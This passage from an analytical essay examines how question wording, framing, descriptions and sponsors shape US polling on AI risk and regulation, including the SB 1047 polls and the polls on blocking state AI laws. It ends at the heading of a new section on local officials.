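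The more serious problem is that respondents may not believe the trade-off is real. ITIF objected that Blue Rose had invented a conflict between workers and companies, and a similar objection applies here. Someone who doubts that safety rules would help China can choose the rules without feeling that they are giving anything up. Change Research's wording makes this easier, because it says the lead would only "potentially" be lost. Few Americans seem to think that AI is helping their country compete. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact on US competition with China over the next ten years, 5% expected it to be positive, 43% expected it to be negative and 30% weren't sure. That question is ambiguous, though, because a "negative" impact could mean either that America falls behind or that the rivalry gets worse.

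So these polls are good evidence that the argument about China doesn't persuade voters when pollsters present it briefly. They are weaker evidence that voters would accept falling behind. In its March 2025 survey, Change Research also found that majorities favoured keeping America's lead in AI and slowing China's progress. Swartz takes this to mean that voters hold both priorities and choose safety when they have to pick one.

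### When loss of control has to compete

None of the questions about China mentions loss of control. Voters who want stricter rules may be thinking of data security, scams or their children. AP-NORC came closer to that topic by asking how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

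People rated each goal separately, so they could have called them all important, but evidently they didn't. Human control came about 30 points ahead of innovation and competition with China, and according to Labow, Democrats and Republicans gave it similar ratings. But "under human control" is as broad as "human oversight" on YouGov's list, and not everyone who rated it highly will have been thinking of AI that nobody can stop.

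The AI Policy Institute asked more explicitly, and 84% of the voters it polled agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. But that statement combines two claims and invites agreement bias, so the true share who see a serious risk is probably lower. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, although this wasn't the most common worry in its poll.

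How highly people rank loss of control depends on what it is compared with. In Quinnipiac's forced choice, more people chose human misuse, though a third of the public still put loss of control first. AI risk of any kind ranks much lower when compared with ordinary political issues, as The Argument's poll showed. Loss of control seems to rank above competition with China and faster innovation, at least when people rate each goal separately.

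Jobs are the hardest case because AP-NORC's respondents gave human control and protecting workers about the same ratings, and none of these pollsters made people choose between the two. If they had, people might well have chosen jobs. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press about the poll, said his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. He also talked about the killer robots in *Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control where AI was going. If a pollster made him choose, he would presumably pick jobs, and the poll would not record what he said about robots.

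## Definitions, descriptions and text shown before the question

Theusch was thinking of both self-driving trucks and killer robots when he talked about AI. When a pollster asks for one opinion of "AI", people have to choose which of these they are judging. The pollster can influence that choice by showing a definition, a description or an article before the question.

### What people picture when they hear "AI"

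In 2025, two large pollsters got seemingly contradictory results when they asked Americans about AI. Ipsos asked whether the benefits of "products and services using artificial intelligence" were greater than the drawbacks, and people split 42% to 41%. When Pew asked about AI in daily life, 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* attributes the contradiction to different ideas of what "AI" is.

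The questions differ in other ways too. Ipsos asked whether people agreed with a favourable statement, so agreement bias would have increased the share of favourable answers. Pew offered a middle answer, which probably attracted many people who were mildly positive. The results may also be compatible, since someone can find a translation app useful and still feel more concerned than excited about AI.

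On 30 October 2025, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to a census-matched sample of 500 American adults, then had an AI interviewer ask what kind of AI they had pictured. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search engines, fitness trackers or medical software, and some had thought of a futuristic AI unlike anything they use.

Answers differed more by whether people had considered only their own lives or society as well. Among those who considered only their own lives, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Second Raven concluded that the answers were "determined entirely by what the respondent was thinking about".

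The study can't show that thinking about one's own life produces a favourable answer, because it didn't assign people to think about either their own lives or society. Those who already disliked AI may have brought up its effects on society to justify an answer they had just given. Two other polls also count against the idea. Pew asked about daily life and Quinnipiac asked in 2026 about "your day-to-day life", yet both got clearly negative results. The phrase "products and services" may matter more, because it suggests things that people have chosen to use.

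Second Raven described its overall result as familiar, but half of its respondents agreed with the statement and 20% disagreed, a 30-point lead, compared with one point in the original Ipsos poll. If two samples can differ that much on the same statement, some of the gap between Ipsos and Pew may also come from who answered. Second Raven recommends AI-assisted interviews, the method it used, so it has a reason to present ordinary polls as inadequate.

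The interviews still help interpret the Ipsos question. People who thought about society talked most about lost jobs, then privacy and surveillance, and also mentioned misinformation and who gains from AI. Loss of control isn't among the concerns Second Raven lists. A statement about products and services is unlikely to bring it to mind, so the even split in the Ipsos poll is poor evidence that Americans are relaxed about that risk.

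### Human-like descriptions

Many critics object to describing AI systems as thinking, deciding or hallucinating, because such words may lead readers to overestimate what the systems can do. If the critics are right, describing AI as "computers that can think for themselves", as the pollster Monmouth did, could by itself raise fears of losing control.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the question in their title, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, on 815 Americans recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or systems that recommend products and videos. The researchers had edited each set of articles into two versions with the same content, one of which used human-like terms for the technology. In the articles on language models,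 people given the human-like version read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

Participants answered questions before and after reading. For loss of control, they rated how much they agreed with statements such as one saying that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. With the two technologies combined, the Bayes factors favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including loss of control, and were inconclusive on the other.

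The experiment's evidence is clear only for recommendation systems, however, and few people are likely to fear losing control of a system like Netflix's. Its result for language models alone, the most important case for loss of control, was inconclusive.

A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Afterwards they took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change for the first result, and about 37 times better for the second. The result on loss of control was again inconclusive, although one would expect such articles to affect views on it.

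The small group may be part of the reason. The questionnaire may be another part, because it used different statements about loss of control before and after the reading, always in the same order. A difference between the statements could therefore hide a change of mind or look like one. The questions on safety testing had the same weakness. The effect on general opinion is more convincing because it came from a single question about AI's overall impact.

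Hou and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results on vocabulary. Inie and others (2024) found that human-like descriptions did not affect trust in AI products overall, and Dorsch and Deroy (2025) got a similar result when they labelled the AI in cars "trustworthy" or "reliable". In both studies, the effect may depend on the product and the exact words. These findings make it less likely that Monmouth's phrase was the main reason for its gloomy result, although a phrase probably stands out more in a one-sentence question than in eight pages of text.

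### Naming a risk or describing a situation

Pollsters can also name a danger or describe a situation in which it might arise. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, tried both on the same 139 students, most of them taking computing or data courses at one private American university. The students rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5. They also rated how risky they found ten uses of AI, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits. The descriptions of these uses didn't mention what might go wrong.

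Concern averaged 3.70 for the named risks and 2.98 for the uses. Privacy and data security scored 3.98 as a named risk, while the smart-home assistant scored 3.14. The gap was smaller for autonomous weapons, which scored 3.81, compared with 3.45 for drones that respond automatically to threats.

Yu and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to apply what the students knew about risk. A simpler explanation is that the question about job losses covers the whole economy, while the matching scenario covers only automation in manufacturing, so it is reasonable to worry more about the first. The comparison therefore can't show that naming a risk exaggerates concern about it. Neither list included extinction or loss of control.

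"General AI risks" scored 2.99, the lowest of all 12 named items. As in YouGov's poll on the end of the human race, a vague question about AI in general seems to understate worries that people express when asked about them specifically.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, ran an experiment on how much a pollster needs to explain. In August 2025 they gave 960 Americans on Prolific one of 24 situations involving an imaginary chatbot called Waso. Half the participants read only how someone was using it, and the other half also read what went wrong. In one situation, the user is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks for a nut-free recipe. In the longer version, Waso suggests a recipe that includes a cereal containing nuts.

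Participants named much the same possible harms whether or not they had read about the failure. For the recipe, they named injury most often, so they apparently didn't need to be told about the nuts to see the danger. Describing a situation made more difference. When Li and colleagues had asked earlier about AI's impact in general, people who mentioned a harm tended to name lost jobs, environmental damage or a decline in critical thinking. Injuries and financial losses became more common answers once participants had a situation to consider.

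The comparison is rough, since only about 20 people saw each version of each situation. It also has limited value for catastrophic risk, because none of the 24 situations involved AI that nobody could stop, and 93% of the participants already used generative AI. People can work out the danger in a recipe because they know what a nut allergy is. They may not be able to work out the danger of an AI system that copies itself to another company's computers, so a pollster who wants opinions on loss of control probably has to describe it, even though the description may influence the answers.

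### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

If describing extinction makes people worry less about present harms, a survey that covers both will get different results depending on which comes first. Critics of extinction warnings argue more broadly that these warnings distract the public and governments from bias, misinformation and other harms AI already causes.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people to test whether such narratives draw attention away from immediate harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions on one subject, either extinction-level risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group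 saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

The table gives the difference between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read nothing. An asterisk marks differences that were still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. A dash means they reported no result.

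| Rating | February, US | May, US and UK | June, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

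The only negative result among the seven for immediate harm came from the May experiment, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. This result narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in the larger June experiment. The February result supports the claim in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, that worries about AI generally add to each other. The commentary treats this as settled, but the other results are too mixed for such a firm conclusion.

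The effects on existential risk were also small, as a rise of 0.28 is 7% of the distance from 1 to 5. The Existential Risk Observatory found rises up to about twice as large after a single news item, but its participants rated the risk before and after reading, which probably led some to think their answer should change. Hoes and Gilardi avoided this by comparing separate groups.

With or without the headlines, people rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm and thought AI less capable of causing it. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is surprising if they were imagining human extinction, which would presumably be worse than biased software. Some may have given extinction a lower impact rating because they didn't believe it would happen, although they were asked to suppose it had.

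A more serious limit is that respondents did not have to prioritize one kind of harm over the other. They could rate both an 8, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. The distraction argument is largely about this competition for attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but notes that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

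Cause and effect are hard to establish there too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction produces hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT led to the investment, which led to more worry about extinction. A pollster can conclude only that asking about extinction early in a questionnaire probably won't lower later ratings of jobs or misinformation much, and might raise them.

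The evidence on whether talk of extinction moves people to act is less favourable than the evidence on whether it distracts them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by four people from campaign and advocacy groups, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition.

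Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while inequality, mental health and existential risk tended to be the least persuasive. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers believe the risk of extinction is real and want policies to reduce it, so they had no obvious motive for making it rank last.

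The method shows only how messages compare with each other. Even the least popular message might persuade many people if they saw it alone, and people may not accurately report what would make them sign a petition. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. In the mental health group, a single line about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the average for the whole theme.

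The middling result for weapons of mass destruction complicates the advice to avoid mentioning catastrophe altogether. A weapon that kills millions is also catastrophic, but people know what a weapon is. The extinction messages may do worse because they are abstract, rather than because the harm is so large. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests other reasons, including a reluctance to think about death, but notes that nobody has tested them directly for AI.

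These findings are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. Reading about extinction can make people rate the danger higher without making them want to do anything about it. A survey that measures only ratings will not detect this difference between concern and salience.

### Surveys that brief people first

Some researchers think the best way to handle the influence of background text is to give every respondent plenty of it from both sides. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland does this with Americans who may know little about a policy. According to its *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, experts from each side check that the briefings are accurate and that the arguments are the strongest available.

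For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. The questionnaire took about 20 minutes and began by explaining what AI is and what it might do for medicine, road safety and the economy. It then presented concerns described as "long term or hypothetical". These included the possibility that criminals or enemies might use AI against power grids or weapons systems, and some AI experts' concern that highly autonomous programs "could become uncontrollable by humans" and cause massive harm.

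The next sentence said that other experts considered these concerns exaggerated. The briefing then listed immediate problems, such as biased decisions, false information and stolen data, as things that had already happened, and cited no experts who played them down. This fairly reflects the evidence, because nobody disputes that AI programs have made biased decisions. But the word "hypothetical" and the immediate rebuttal give respondents two reasons to take loss of control less seriously, so low concern after this briefing would be hard to interpret.

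The survey's main results are about other subjects. Respondents read arguments for and against each proposal, rated how convincing the arguments were, and then took a position.

| Proposal | Favour | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Test AI programs before they make important decisions about people | 79% | 20% |
| Audit such programs already in use | 78% | 23% |
| Make companies tell the government how they trained an AI program | 74% | 26% |
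| Label deepfakes | 80% | 20% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 20% |

None of these five proposals is mainly about AI that people can't stop. The survey also included a question about an international treaty to ban weapons that can fire without a human decision. A majority in both parties favoured the treaty, and 81% found convincing an argument that such weapons were too risky and needed human control. That question is closer to loss of control, but a weapon that fires on its own may still be doing what its owner intended.

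People found most of the arguments on both sides convincing. 84% were convinced by an argument for testing that cited an AI program that had wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud, and 69% by an argument against it, that federal officials would build their own biases into the tests. At least 53% (84 + 69 − 100) found both convincing. The gap was wider for "very convincing", at 47% and 25%. When people find nearly every argument convincing, their final choice is more informative than their ratings of the arguments.

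Even the final choice needs to be interpreted with some care. The testing proposal was favoured by 79% of respondents, but only 70% rated it above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". So at least 9% favoured a proposal they rated just tolerable or worse. Almost nobody is recorded as undecided, and the respondents came from opt-in panels.

The Program for Public Consultation reported that its director, Steven Kull, concluded that Americans are wary of government regulation but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI". *Large bipartisan majorities favor government regulation of AI*, by Kull, Lewitus and Thomas, describes an earlier survey by the program that also found large majorities in both parties for seven proposals. The pattern at least holds when people hear opposing arguments.

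One objection is that almost nobody outside the survey has had the briefing. When asked, before they saw the proposals, how much they had heard about the concerns the questionnaire described, 35% of respondents said a little or nothing at all. Their final answers are largely a product of the previous 20 minutes. For a politician who wants to know how voters would react to a bill tomorrow, an ordinary poll is a better guide. Voters who do learn about the bill may get their information from one side's advertisements.

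Supporters of briefings can reply that an uninformed answer isn't the public's real view either if people made it up on the spot. An informed answer is better evidence of what people would want after thinking about the issue, which may matter more for a law meant to last decades. But it can't measure salience, because respondents who have just spent 20 minutes on AI are already thinking about it.

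The program also didn't measure how much the briefing changed opinions, since it didn't ask for people's positions on the proposals beforehand or give a second group the questions without the briefing. Rethink Priorities had found nearly as much support for a federal AI agency in 2023 without a long briefing. The policy was different, but the result suggests that many of the program's respondents would have favoured regulation anyway.

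## Describing a policy to respondents

Most pollsters describe a bill in a few sentences, and respondents who have never heard of it have little else to go on. In 2024, these descriptions largely determined whether Californians appeared to support SB 1047, the state AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. One poll found 77% in favour and another found opponents ahead by 18 points, so each side had a poll to cite.

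### Eight polls on one bill

Groups on both sides of SB 1047 paid for polls. The first came from the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, an official co-sponsor of the bill, and David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) gives its wording. Another co-sponsor had YouGov put almost the same description to voters nationwide, and Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports the results. AIPI ran three polls alone, starting with the one in Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), and a fourth with Dean Ball. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned a poll, and *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) contains the full questions. *Poll* (Hetrick, 2024) reports a survey by three universities with no stake in the bill.

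| Sponsor | Dates, 2024 | Sample | What respondents read about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters | Tests and safeguards against catastrophic harm | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests and liability, with both sides' arguments | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters | Apparently much the same as in July | 65% | 25% |
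| Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | New agency, fines for startups, companies leaving | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI | Late August | Californians | Safety tests and liability | 70% | Not given |
| Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 US registered voters | Almost the same as in May | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI and Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | Safety protocols, audits and a new board, with both sides' arguments | 62% | 25% |
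| Three universities | 12–25 September | 1,685 likely voters | Safety measures for advanced AI | 57% | 15% |

Only the Chamber's poll found more opposition than support. Its interviews began four days after AIPI's early-August poll ended, so a change in public opinion can't explain a 37-point difference in support. The "neutral" answer that the Chamber offered and 26% chose can't explain it either, because among people who took a side, 72% backed the bill in AIPI's poll (65 ÷ 90) and 38% in the Chamber's (28 ÷ 74).

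The rise in AIPI's own figures, from 59% to 65% to 70%, is weaker evidence of growing popularity than it looks. The first two polls each had a margin of error of about five points. From the first poll to the second, opposition also rose, and the share of unsure respondents fell from 22% to about 10%.

Whether a poll offered a "not sure" option also affected how its results sounded. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) took its headline from a second question, which asked whether Newsom should sign the bill and offered only "sign it" and "reject it". AIPI's July poll of Californians had also asked about signing the bill but included a "not sure" option, and 52% said sign, 14% said veto and 34% weren't sure. Even fewer, 47%, wanted their own representatives to vote for the bill, although 59% had just said they supported it.

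### The Chamber's description

The Chamber told respondents that SB 1047 would create a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". The version then before lawmakers, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have set up a Frontier Model Division to review companies' yearly reports, issue guidance, charge fees and update the definition of covered models. But the Chamber exaggerated the Division's power, because companies would have written their own safety plans and only had to "consider" its guidance.

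Next, respondents read that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. The amount was about right, since the fine could be up to 10% of the price of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million. But the bill covered newly trained models only if they cost at least $100 million, which The American Prospect said was more than the estimated training cost of any model known at the time. The bill also covered companies that did a very large amount of further training on such a model. It initially set no minimum cost for that training, but lawmakers later added one of $10 million. A startup with enough investors could spend these sums, but few people would describe it as small.

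The Chamber said companies would owe these fines for failing to implement "orders from state bureaucrats". Under the bill, the fines were for breaking duties written into the law itself, and state officials would have had to sue to collect them.

The only argument the Chamber included was that burdensome rules might drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. Opponents of the bill made that argument, but the bill would still have covered a company that left if it did business in the state. Respondents read no argument in favour of the bill, and nothing about safety tests or catastrophic harm.

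They had also just read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, and 80% had said it was important for the state to lead the industry. The 11 million figure is about a hundred times the number of people working in one AI-related sector in 2023, which CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) put at 111,259.

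Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. That defence covers the size of the fines but not the question's references to small startups or bureaucrats' orders. Teri Olle, director of one of the co-sponsoring groups, pointed out that even with this wording the Chamber couldn't get a majority against the bill.

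### AIPI's description

AIPI told respondents that the bill would require companies developing "advanced AI" to conduct safety tests, and would make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. This description was much closer to the bill, but it also left out the $100 million threshold, the Frontier Model Division, the outside audits and the compliance certificates that executives would have had to sign under penalty of perjury. It made the penalties sound narrower than they were, since the July version allowed fines for violations that had harmed nobody.

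That last error probably didn't win the bill extra support. AIPI's *Poll* reports that in its early-August survey, 17% of voters agreed with a proposal by the AI company Anthropic to hold developers liable only after a catastrophe, while 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred.

AIPI gave arguments from both sides, ending with the opponents'. Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents said the bill would create needless red tape, push companies out of California and hurt small and open-source developers most. AIPI also described opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which makes opponents sound less reasonable than some of them were. For example, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom CalChamber quoted against the bill, had called it "well-meaning".

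AIPI's July results rule out two simple explanations for the opposition to the bill in the Chamber's poll. The warning about companies leaving can't explain it alone, because AIPI's respondents read that too and still favoured the bill by 59% to 20%. Nor can the new agency, since 53% supported the Frontier Model Division and 13% opposed it when AIPI asked about it separately, with 34% unsure. That leaves the Chamber's description of the bill, which presented harm to small startups as a fact, where AIPI had presented it as opponents' worry, and gave people no reason to want the law. The earlier question about jobs may have added to the effect. Nobody has tested these possible causes separately.

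### What the joint poll settled

For the September poll, AIPI and Ball described the bill as requiring safety protocols, audits and proof of compliance from developers of large models. They also mentioned lawsuits by the state's attorney general and a new board "to regulate these AI models". The description matches the version the California Legislature had passed, except for the board's role. Lawmakers had dropped the Frontier Model Division, and the board's main job was to approve another agency's regulations, including the definition of the models covered. Overstating the board's power would, if anything, have lowered support for the bill.

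On this question, 62% supported the bill, a lead of 37 points. AIPI then presented more of the opponents' case, including that lawmakers should deal with current harms first and leave long-term risks to the federal government. When asked which side they agreed with more, 54% of respondents chose supporters and 28% chose opponents. The lead fell to 15 points, 48% to 33%, on a further question that named prominent people and groups on each side.

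Some of that fall comes from the change of question, since agreeing with one side's arguments isn't the same as supporting a bill. But the names also seem to have had an effect. Between the second and third questions, agreement with supporters fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats but barely changed among Republicans, going from 46% to 47%. The named opponents included two well-known Democrats, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, while Elon Musk was among the supporters. Democrats may well have paid more attention to Pelosi's name than to an argument about open-source software.

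The joint poll shows that AIPI's earlier results did not depend on friendly wording. A critic of the bill helped write the new question, and support was about the same as before. The universities' poll supports the same conclusion.

The dispute with the Chamber is harder to settle, because Ball and the Chamber objected to the bill for different reasons. In the first question, opponents warned that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI. They didn't mention lost jobs, the Chamber's main theme, and most people probably care more about jobs than about open-source AI. A split-ballot experiment with the Chamber's wording and the joint wording, like the one Schuman ran on pound animals, would have shown how much of the gap was due to the description.

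### A pause in AI development

YouGov randomly divided 1,000 people among three wordings of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. One group saw only the question, and 57% supported a pause while 22% opposed it. Another group first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause in a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and 61% supported it while 19% opposed it. The third group read the same statement, followed by critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that has enormous benefits. In that group, 60% supported a pause and 20% opposed it.

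With about 333 people per group, two results had to differ by 7 or 8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. So the experiment rules out a large effect from these arguments but not a modest one. A few days earlier, YouGov had used the second wording with its much larger sample, and support was 69%. The same wording gave results 8 points apart in the two polls, twice the largest gap between the three wordings in the experiment. The earlier poll came soon after the open letter, and its question was in a different place in the questionnaire.

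Rethink Priorities found 51% support with its more cautious wording. Its question also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, and another 4% said they didn't know. About 20% of YouGov's respondents had also taken no side on the balanced wording, so most of the people who chose "neutral" would probably have said "not sure" in YouGov's poll. The other changes in wording, or the different sample, must therefore account for much of the 9-point drop in support.

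The three YouGov groups answered the same final question about the same policy, and only the arguments before it differed. But the Chamber and AIPI described what SB 1047 would do so differently that their respondents were in effect judging two different bills.

### Blocking state AI laws

Polls on who should regulate AI show a similar problem. The Chamber asked where policies for safe AI were best addressed, and 51% said at the federal level and 25% at the state level. A month later, the joint poll asked whether California should take the lead "if Congress remains inactive". 47% said it should, while 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate AI. Many people may prefer federal rules but want state rules as long as there are no federal ones.

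This question became a national one in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI.

| Poll | What respondents considered | For blocking state laws | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | A ten-year block, as part of the budget bill | Not given | 59% |
| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy, or 50 states with their own | 71% | 29% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws | 35% | 52% |
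| Demand Progress, same poll | One national standard, or a national minimum that states can add to | 34% | 53% |
| YouGov, November 2025 | The federal government blocking state AI laws | About a third | About a third |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | A block, as part of a military spending bill | 19% | 57% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A block, state laws until Congress acts, or state laws indefinitely | 16% | 70% |

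The most striking contrast is between two polls taken within the same four days, one from TechNet, which represents technology companies, and one from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress. TechNet (2025) asked people to choose between a single national "development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own", even if neither was exactly right, and offered no "don't know" option. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) also included a national standard, but the alternative was a federal minimum that states could add to, which most people chose.

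TechNet's question left out the option that most people seem to want, which is regulation by both the states and the federal government. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), 73% of voters wanted both. People who want both have to give one up in TechNet's question, and a single set of rules sounds simpler than fifty. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025) reports a similar result from that June, 76% to 24%, so the 71% was not a chance result, and it fairly measures which of two incomplete options people prefer.

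The AI Policy Institute's 2026 result could support either side of the debate over state AI laws. Half of voters would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20% would let them act indefinitely. The institute adds these groups together to conclude that 70% want states to keep some authority. But TechNet could add the same 50% to the 16% who favour a complete block and report that 66% would leave AI to federal rules once Congress passes them.

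Changing the alternative reversed Republicans' preference within Demand Progress's poll. In the first question, they favoured letting states make their own AI laws by 47% to 41%. When one option was a single national standard, they preferred the national standard by 46% to 38%. These leads are small and come from a subgroup of the sample, but the change is in the direction one would expect from TechNet's result.

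Both sponsors also asked related questions first, which reminded people of a reason to give the answer the sponsor wanted. Demand Progress had just asked whether people trusted AI companies to prioritize safety, and 70% said they did not. TechNet offered its choice right after a question about global leadership.

YouGov's plain version of the question suggests there was little settled opinion. *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025) gives five shares from 14,928 adults: 14, 20, 17, 19 and 30%. If they follow the usual order, from strong support to "not sure", 34% supported blocking state laws, 36% opposed it and 30% were not sure. The same month, the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov asked voters about Congress adding such a block to "a military spending bill", and 57% were opposed. Some of that opposition must be dislike of putting unrelated measures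 into a defence bill. Common Sense Media's 59% has the same weakness, since its question was about the budget bill.

Asking people to agree with a slogan produced a larger majority than asking about the provision itself. Common Sense Media, which was campaigning against the block, also asked voters whether they agreed that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". 81% agreed, 22 points more than opposed the provision. Loaded verbs don't always have as large an effect. In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, asked voters in Jay Obernolte's California district about the congressman's efforts to "weaken" the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk. 56% were opposed, only slightly more than in Demand Progress's national poll.

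Naming the politicians behind a proposal seems to have more effect. Among Democrats in Demand Progress's poll, 30% thought states should not be allowed to make AI laws and 57% thought they should. After reading that the bill to block those laws came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans, 14% wanted their leaders to support it and 71% to oppose it. The questions differ, but people with no firm view on a technical bill can use the names as a guide, as with Pelosi and SB 1047.

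### When the majority changes sides

The AI Policy Institute's 2026 report, *The AI Safety Majority*, presents support for regulation as stable. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support was highest, at 78%, when voters chose between mandatory standards and no regulation, and lowest, at 59%, when the proposal was to put the most capable models through national-security tests. Voters also preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

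But these questions differ in policy as well as wording, so the 19-point range doesn't measure how much wording matters. In the main forced-choice questions, the institute described the standards as a way to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. It included counterarguments but didn't try a description as hostile as the Chamber's. The eight results show that support holds across several sympathetic descriptions, a more limited finding than the report's title implies.

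The report's questions on local data centres repeat the pattern of its questions on banning more powerful AI. The institute described the ban in identical words both times but changed the alternative. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose the ban. Only 38% chose it over a data centre with mandatory safeguards, which 47% preferred.

In these polls, adding arguments to a fixed description usually moved support by a few points. Names and party labels could move it by ten points or more among people who recognised them. The majority changed sides when the pollster altered what the policy would do or what people would get instead. A reader can check a pollster's description of an actual bill against its text. A description of what people would get instead is harder to check, because that depends on what lawmakers would do if the bill failed. In 2025,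 nobody knew whether Congress would replace state AI laws with anything.

The majorities for SB 1047 don't appear to have depended on naming a catastrophe. In AIPI's July poll, 67% supported testing large models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, and 70% supported holding developers liable for such harm. Slightly more, 73%, supported a provision on cybersecurity and testing that didn't mention catastrophe. If Hetrick's summary is close to the wording the universities used, they mentioned only "safety measures", and supporters still outnumbered opponents by almost four to one. Californians seem to have wanted AI safety rules whether or not a pollster brought up biological weapons, so their support for the bill is poor evidence of how much they feared a catastrophe.

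## What officials think about AI risk and about voters

Politicians also answer surveys about AI, and most of these surveys leave out the same risks as polls of the public. When politicians read polls of voters, they already have their own ideas of what AI will do and what voters want.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

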